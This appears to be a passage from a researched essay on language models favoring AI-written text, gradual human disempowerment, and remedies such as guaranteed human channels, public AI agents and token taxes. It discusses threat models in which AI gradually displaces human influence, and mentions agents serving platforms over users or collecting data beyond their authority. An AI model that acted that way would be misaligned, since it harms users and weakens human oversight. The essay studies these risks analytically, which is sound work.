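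People who at first lose only ties can later lose on merit. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills that they think AI will replace. If the potter's apprentice sees that careful writing brings no sales, they have little reason to learn it, and after a few years the AI listing really is better. Correcting the evaluator at that point would not restore the tie.

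In this example, though, the bias excludes only human writing. The potter can have AI write her listings and still sell bowls she made by hand. AI that made better bowls for less money would end her business, but a bias toward AI prose only makes her use AI to stay in business. The bias therefore contributes to a loss of human influence mainly at the second step of the chain, by giving people a reason to act through AI even when they could do the work just as well themselves.

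The bias should also be easier to remove. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If AI runs a warehouse better than people do, a law that requires human managers costs the company money. Making an evaluator treat equally good offers equally takes some work, but its users lose nothing else. They may not gain much either, as the arithmetic of competition showed, so someone else may have to require the fix.

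### Do votes and property protect people?

The potter's rival uses AI but is still a person who has a vote and a bank account and can dismiss an agent. A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter uses AI, and no AI evaluator ranks it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the AI and change the arrangement. Influence is permanently lost only when people have no realistic way to restore it.

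Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could keep votes and considerable wealth. In the milder outcome, which they call "relative disempowerment," people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct $95 of every $100 spent and AI systems direct $5. If spending by people grows by 2% a year and spending by AI systems grows by 10%, people will spend more than twice as much after 40 years, but their share of the total will have fallen from 95% to 48%.

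Whether that is a loss of influence depends on who controls the AI systems. If the potter owns shares in a company whose agents do the spending, and its shareholders can still direct those agents, people remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This example shows that property can fail to protect its owners, but because the power went to other people, it doesn't show that people as a whole could lose out to AI.

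AI can't outvote people, but it could still weaken the influence of their votes, because politicians may rely on it to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters may rely on it for news. An AI-favoring bias could also affect which public comments officials read. Suppose a town asks for comments on a plan to restrict kilns, and an official has a model pick the ten most convincing letters from a thousand. The potter's letter could lose to AI-written ones, as her listings do, although her vote at the next election would still count in full. None of the studies of AI-favoring bias discussed so far tested public comments, so this is only a possibility.

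### Would people and institutions push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, political movements and conflict, along with early decisions that set a technology on a particular path. They also tend to assume AI spreads similarly everywhere. Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections could soften job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control how companies deploy AI. So there may be several outcomes instead of one global decline.

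Pushback can change where the process ends as well as how fast it goes. Suppose agents take over 10% of people's remaining decisions each year. Without resistance, agents eventually make nearly all of them. If voters, courts and customers also return 5% of the agents' decisions to people each year, the agents' share levels off:

agents' final share = 10 / (10 + 5) = 67%

The disagreement is largely about what happens to that 5%. Jedlička expects resistance to grow as more people lose work or autonomy, especially since many of them are now skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. Screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken, because people would have less money and bargaining power, and AI could help governments prevent protests. If the 5% shrinks toward zero, the agents' share rises toward 100%.

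Both have some historical support. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. On the other side, Britain's recent rules against driving test bots show that a government can still respond when software crowds people out.

People excluded only by an AI-favoring bias may find it harder to organize than people who lose their jobs. As more people adopt AI, those who write without it become a smaller minority. People who adopt AI are also worse off if they have to pay the gate tax, but they may see it as an ordinary business expense.

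*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government whose AI systems steer attention toward visible crises and away from slower problems. In the simulation, human ability to govern declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as ways to contest the AI's decisions. But the model assumes that each loss of human ability leads to more delegation, so it shows how such a decline could happen and isn't evidence that one is likely. Jedlička's objection seems to apply to this model as well.

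The speed of the process is also in dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and transform society, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't imply that its effects will be small.

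Slow change would give people more time to notice a bias and correct it. But an uncorrected bias would also matter more, because it brings exclusion forward by more years when AI overtakes people slowly. The pace will probably vary too. A court may take years to change how it uses evidence, while an online marketplace can replace its shopping assistant overnight. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore more reassuring about the potter's legal rights than about her sales.

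### What would support or weaken the link?

Each step in the chain suggests something that researchers could observe:

| Step | Would support the link | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Newer models still favor AI text in real shops and hiring, even when they also see prices and full CVs | With that information, equally good assisted and unassisted people do equally well |
| Delegation | People approve agents' choices without looking, and later say they wanted something else | Agents choose what people would have chosen with time to think |
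| Adaptation | Companies change products to suit agents although customers like them less | Companies that do this lose sales |
| Reversal | People who give up their agents can't find work or get served | People and companies stop using agents without much loss |

Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including how much AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and how much popular culture people still create. These would track how far AI has replaced human participation, but not whether people have lost influence. For example, unsupervised spending could rise even if agents only buy what their users want.

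Rising wages could be misleading too. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wage growth would therefore not refute their argument, which makes the argument hard to test early.

A more direct test would have people make a random sample of their own decisions before seeing what their agents would choose. If people's choices matched their agents' less over time, agents would be replacing human judgment. Growing agreement would be harder to interpret, because the agents might have learned their users' preferences, or those preferences might have shifted toward the agents' choices. Researchers could start to tell these apart by checking whether the choices of people without agents changed in the same way.

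## Would guaranteed human channels or publicly provided agents help?

A guaranteed human channel lets people deal with an institution through a person, without using AI, so the potter could go on writing for herself. A public agent is an AI agent that a public body provides free or at low cost, so she could switch to AI at little or no expense. Either could reduce her losses, but a human channel helps only where a person really makes the decision, and a public agent doesn't reduce the bias against people who decline to use it.

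### What do existing rules guarantee?

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the automation is necessary for a contract, or the law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the organization must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

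The rule would probably apply if an employer's model rejected the potter with no human involvement, but it might not if a recruiter looked over the model's rankings before approving them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The requirement of a significant effect excludes much more. When a shopping assistant passes over one of her bowls, the potter loses a $40 sale, which is hardly comparable to a legal effect. Article 22 concerns individual decisions, so several hundred such losses probably wouldn't qualify either, even though they could ruin her business. She would also have to know that a model had rejected her before she could ask for a person to review the decision.

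The article may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the package would replace the right with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. An organization could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Since hiring someone means entering into a contract, this could make it easier for employers to justify automatic rejection.

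The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the ban in principle, with limited exceptions. They adopted their opinion in February 2026 (European Data Protection Board announcement, *Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed on their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

A newer EU directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Eurlexa, 2023), has applied since June 19, 2026, to financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as loans and insurance. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers can ask for a person before they sign, and in justified cases afterward. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), this help should be free and available during business hours. The European Parliament says its purpose is to help consumers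 understand how the contract would affect their finances. So the person has to explain the loan but doesn't have to decide whether to grant it. The potter couldn't use this right for her kiln loan, because someone who borrows for a business isn't acting as a consumer.

Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) contains the most detailed of these guarantees. It applies to central government, to companies that provide basic services such as water, electricity, transport and post, and to other large companies that sell to consumers. A company counts as large if it has at least 250 workers, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and phone companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules.

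Under the law, these organizations can't rely on bots alone for customer service. A customer who phones or writes online can ask for a person at any point, and companies must answer 95% of such requests within three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026), so it is too early to know how well the law works.

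The Spanish law also requires organizations to accept queries and complaints by post and phone. Some public services keep a phone line for narrower reasons, as Britain's driving test agency does for learners whose online booking it has suspended. But an offline channel isn't necessarily a human one. An office could scan the potter's handwritten letter and have a language model summarize it, so the bias could affect her even though she never used a computer.

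The Spanish and financial rules protect people as customers, but the potter mostly encounters AI-favoring bias as a seller, job applicant and blogger. Neither rule guarantees her a human to contact in those roles.

### When would a person actually help?

Staff often see a model's recommendation before they decide. If the 10-point gap in approvals in the kiln loan example came from a model that read business plans, a bank employee could remove it by judging each plan independently. An employee who follows the model in some cases removes only part of it:

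remaining gap = original gap × share of cases in which the employee follows the model

At 90%, the gap is still nine points, and the potter has spent an afternoon at the bank for a one-point improvement. A stricter rule could require staff to record their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation. A bank could test whether seeing the recommendation changes staff decisions by hiding it in a random half of cases and comparing the results.

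An independent employee can also repeat an earlier bias. In the original version of the example, the whole gap came from a marketplace that had reduced the potter's sales, so an employee applying the same sales threshold would refuse her just as often. To correct for the marketplace's bias, the employee would need to know about it and have permission to make an exception.

The time an employer spends on human review depends on how many applicants request it. If reading every application takes 24 hours per hire, as estimated earlier, reading only the tenth whose applicants request human review takes 2.4 hours. But applicants could have their AI agents request it automatically after a rejection, and the employer would be back to reading nearly every application. Requiring people to ask in person would prevent this, but it would disadvantage applicants who live far away or can't easily travel.

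Institutions might try to recover the extra cost from the people who use the human channel. If handling a case costs $1 with AI and $12 with a person, charging the $11 difference would create another gate tax, this time for avoiding AI. The EU directive and the Spanish law both rule this out by making the service free.

A slow channel can also be useless if places run out before applications are processed. If a college fills a pottery course in order of application and people using agents take every place within an hour, an applicant whose paper form takes a week to process has no chance. The college could reserve places for paper applicants in proportion to their numbers, such as 15% of places if 15% of applicants use paper. The three-minute target in Spain's law doesn't address this, because it concerns how soon someone answers the phone.

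Using the human channel could also carry a stigma. Suppose 100 people go to a bank's human desk because they dislike AI, and 10% of them would default on a loan. Another 100 go because the bank's model has already rejected them, and 30% of them would default. The desk's default rate is 20%. A lender that knows only this average would consider the potter twice as risky as she is. Recording whether someone came to the desk first or after a rejection would solve much of this problem.

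It is also possible that being known as a human writer would help her, as the labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment suggest.

The most serious gap is in sales, where a human channel offers the least protection and the measured AI-favoring bias was strongest. A law can require a bank to provide an employee, but product listings are chosen by shoppers, who may ask an assistant to find a salad bowl, and it would be strange to require them to read the listings themselves.

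### What would a public agent provide?

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency," the idea that every citizen is entitled to access to an AI agent. It borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should fairly distribute "primary goods," which are useful to people whatever their goals. On this view, everyone should be able to use an agent good enough to make a real difference, even if some people have better ones or more of them. Having agents on sale isn't enough to meet that standard.

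They leave open how good that agent should be, and whether governments should run one or subsidize private ones. Which option is cheaper depends on the number of users. Suppose a private subscription costs $20 a month, while a public agent costs $100 million a year to maintain plus $5 a month for each user. Subsidies are cheaper below about 556,000 users. With a million users, the public agent costs $160 million a year and subsidies cost $240 million. Subsidies would let people choose among companies, but the companies might raise prices if the government were paying.

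Existing national programs don't provide agents. Estonia's AI Leap program began giving upper-secondary students free access to AI chatbots in the 2025–26 school year. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, in September 2025. Neither would look for clay or apply for jobs for the potter. Sharp and colleagues stress that access to a model is different from access to a working agent, which also needs connections to other services and software to plan its steps. They point to Taiwan's digital public services as a sign that governments can widen access, though they call the record of government-led digital projects mixed.

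### Would a public agent be good enough?

A public agent has to keep up with paid ones mainly where agents compete, as in bargaining. In Anthropic's Project Deal, buyers with the weaker model paid $2.45 more per item. If a public agent were that much worse than a paid one, someone who made ten such purchases a month would overpay by $24.50, which is more than a $20 subscription would cost.

This gap could reopen after every upgrade. A government that bought a good model in 2026 and kept it for five years would leave its citizens bargaining against much newer ones. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how far free agents trail paid ones on standard tests. A government could, for example, require its public agent to score within a set margin of the best paid ones.

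Pattison and colleagues mention another suggestion, to have agents deal only with others of similar ability. That might protect the potter from a supplier with a much better agent, but she would lose access to that supplier's clay.

The quality of a public agent matters for writing too. Models share a preference for AI prose, so text from a public agent would probably get much of the same advantage as text from a paid one. But if a government saved money by choosing a small model, like the two that did badly in Pagan and colleagues' study, its users could be at a disadvantage to people who pay for an agent.

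### Whose interests would it serve?

A human agent, such as a lawyer or broker, has legal duties of loyalty, care and obedience to the client. Pattison and colleagues want AI agents to work within similar limits. They worry that online platforms will push users toward the platforms' own agents, which may serve the platform first.

A public agent has a different conflict of interest. Suppose the potter wants to dispute a tax bill, and the ministry that oversees the tax office runs her agent. The ministry might never tell the agent to give bad advice, but it would have little reason to make the agent better at arguing against the ministry. One solution would be to have an independent body run the agent, much as a public defender takes a salary from the state but owes loyalty to the client.

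The agent would also learn a lot about the potter, including her debts, her health and what she was willing to pay. Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent exceeds its authority if it collects training data for its developer while working for a user. The same principle could prohibit a public agent from passing the potter's conversations to the tax office. Pattison and colleagues also propose that when people can use a website anonymously, their agents should be able to prove that someone has authorized them without revealing who.

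Even a loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. Pattison and colleagues describe a standard taking shape in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both its user and the website. They argue instead that people should normally be able to send an agent wherever they can go themselves, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. This right might help the potter as much as a free agent would. It would need exceptions, since limits on automated booking exist to protect people without bots.

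Sharp and colleagues warn that if a government guarantees access through a single company, it could become locked in to that supplier and weaken competition. An outage would also do the most harm to people with no alternative, who are likely the people the program was meant to help. Letting users move their instructions and records to another agent would reduce the risk of relying on one supplier. An agent that explains what it is doing would also reduce it, because users would gradually learn to do more for themselves.

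### Could a tax on AI pay for it?

A token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI companies bill for, could help fund public agents. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for more research on such a tax in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They want it mainly to protect government revenue as AI replaces taxable work, and don't reserve the money for public agents.

The tax would be a percentage of what a company bills. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, so even countries without AI companies would get revenue. At a rate of 10%, raising the $160 million for the public agent above would take $1.6 billion in taxable sales.

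Collecting the tax would be difficult, because only the AI company can see everything its model generates, and it could underreport the amount. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models check the reported amount. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard rate based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the company's systems. The first two methods don't work well enough yet, so for now the tax would depend on audits, the most intrusive method. Companies that run open models on their own computers could avoid the tax altogether.

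The tax as proposed is also poorly suited to this purpose. It applies to final consumers and exempts AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A job applicant would therefore pay tax on the model that writes her cover letter, while the employer would pay none on the model whose bias makes her need that help. If AI companies passed on the full tax, her $20 subscription would rise to $22, and the gate tax would rise too. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI. Free public agents would protect those people, but only if the agents were available before the tax took effect.

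### How do the remedies compare?

A publicly provided agent gives people AI help for free. A guaranteed human channel keeps some decisions away from the biased evaluator, so people encounter the bias less often. Correcting the evaluator removes the bias itself and so prevents it from compounding.

The earlier job lottery, with 100 jobs for 1,000 applicants and 1.5 tickets for each AI-assisted application, shows how differently human channels and public agents affect people. Suppose half of the applicants already pay for AI, 40% would use it if it were free, and 10% refuse to use it. Suppose also that the public agent is as good as the paid ones, and that everyone without AI help uses the human channel if there is one. The table shows each applicant's chance of getting a job.

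| Remedy | Pays for AI | Would use free AI | Refuses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Free public agent | 10.3% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Human reader who decides independently | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Human reader who follows the model in 90% of cases | 11.8% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Evaluator with half the bias | 11.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Free public agent and half the bias | 10.2% | 10.2% | 8.2% |

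The free agent helps the 40% who wanted one but hurts those who refuse it, because they now compete with more assisted applicants. It could also reduce pressure to correct the evaluator, since fewer people would still be losing out. Sharp and colleagues warn that if public services come to be designed around agents, people without one will be at a disadvantage. A free agent would give officials a reason to design services that way.

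This is an argument for providing a human channel alongside the free agent. In the example, half of all applicants would use the human channel without the free agent, and reading their applications would take about 12 hours per hire. With the agent, only the 10% who refuse AI would need the human channel, and reading their applications would take about 2.4 hours per hire. Everyone would have a 10% chance of a job if the readers decided independently.

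Correcting the evaluator would achieve the same result without any extra reading, and would also help applicants who didn't know their writing style was a problem. But the fixes researchers have tested in résumé screening removed only part of the bias, and someone would have to require them. Discrimination law generally protects characteristics such as race, sex and age, not writing without AI. A new rule could require companies to run paired tests on their screening models and publish the choice share beside a human baseline. Employers could then see the bias before buying a model, which addresses one of the main reasons competition might fail to remove it.

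Correcting the evaluator wouldn't reduce the advantage of sending more applications. A public agent could let the potter apply as widely as her rivals do, but if everyone used one that way, employers would have even more applications to screen, and a cap on applications would cost less than providing agents. Of the three remedies, only correcting the evaluator would let her keep writing her own shop listings without losing sales for it.
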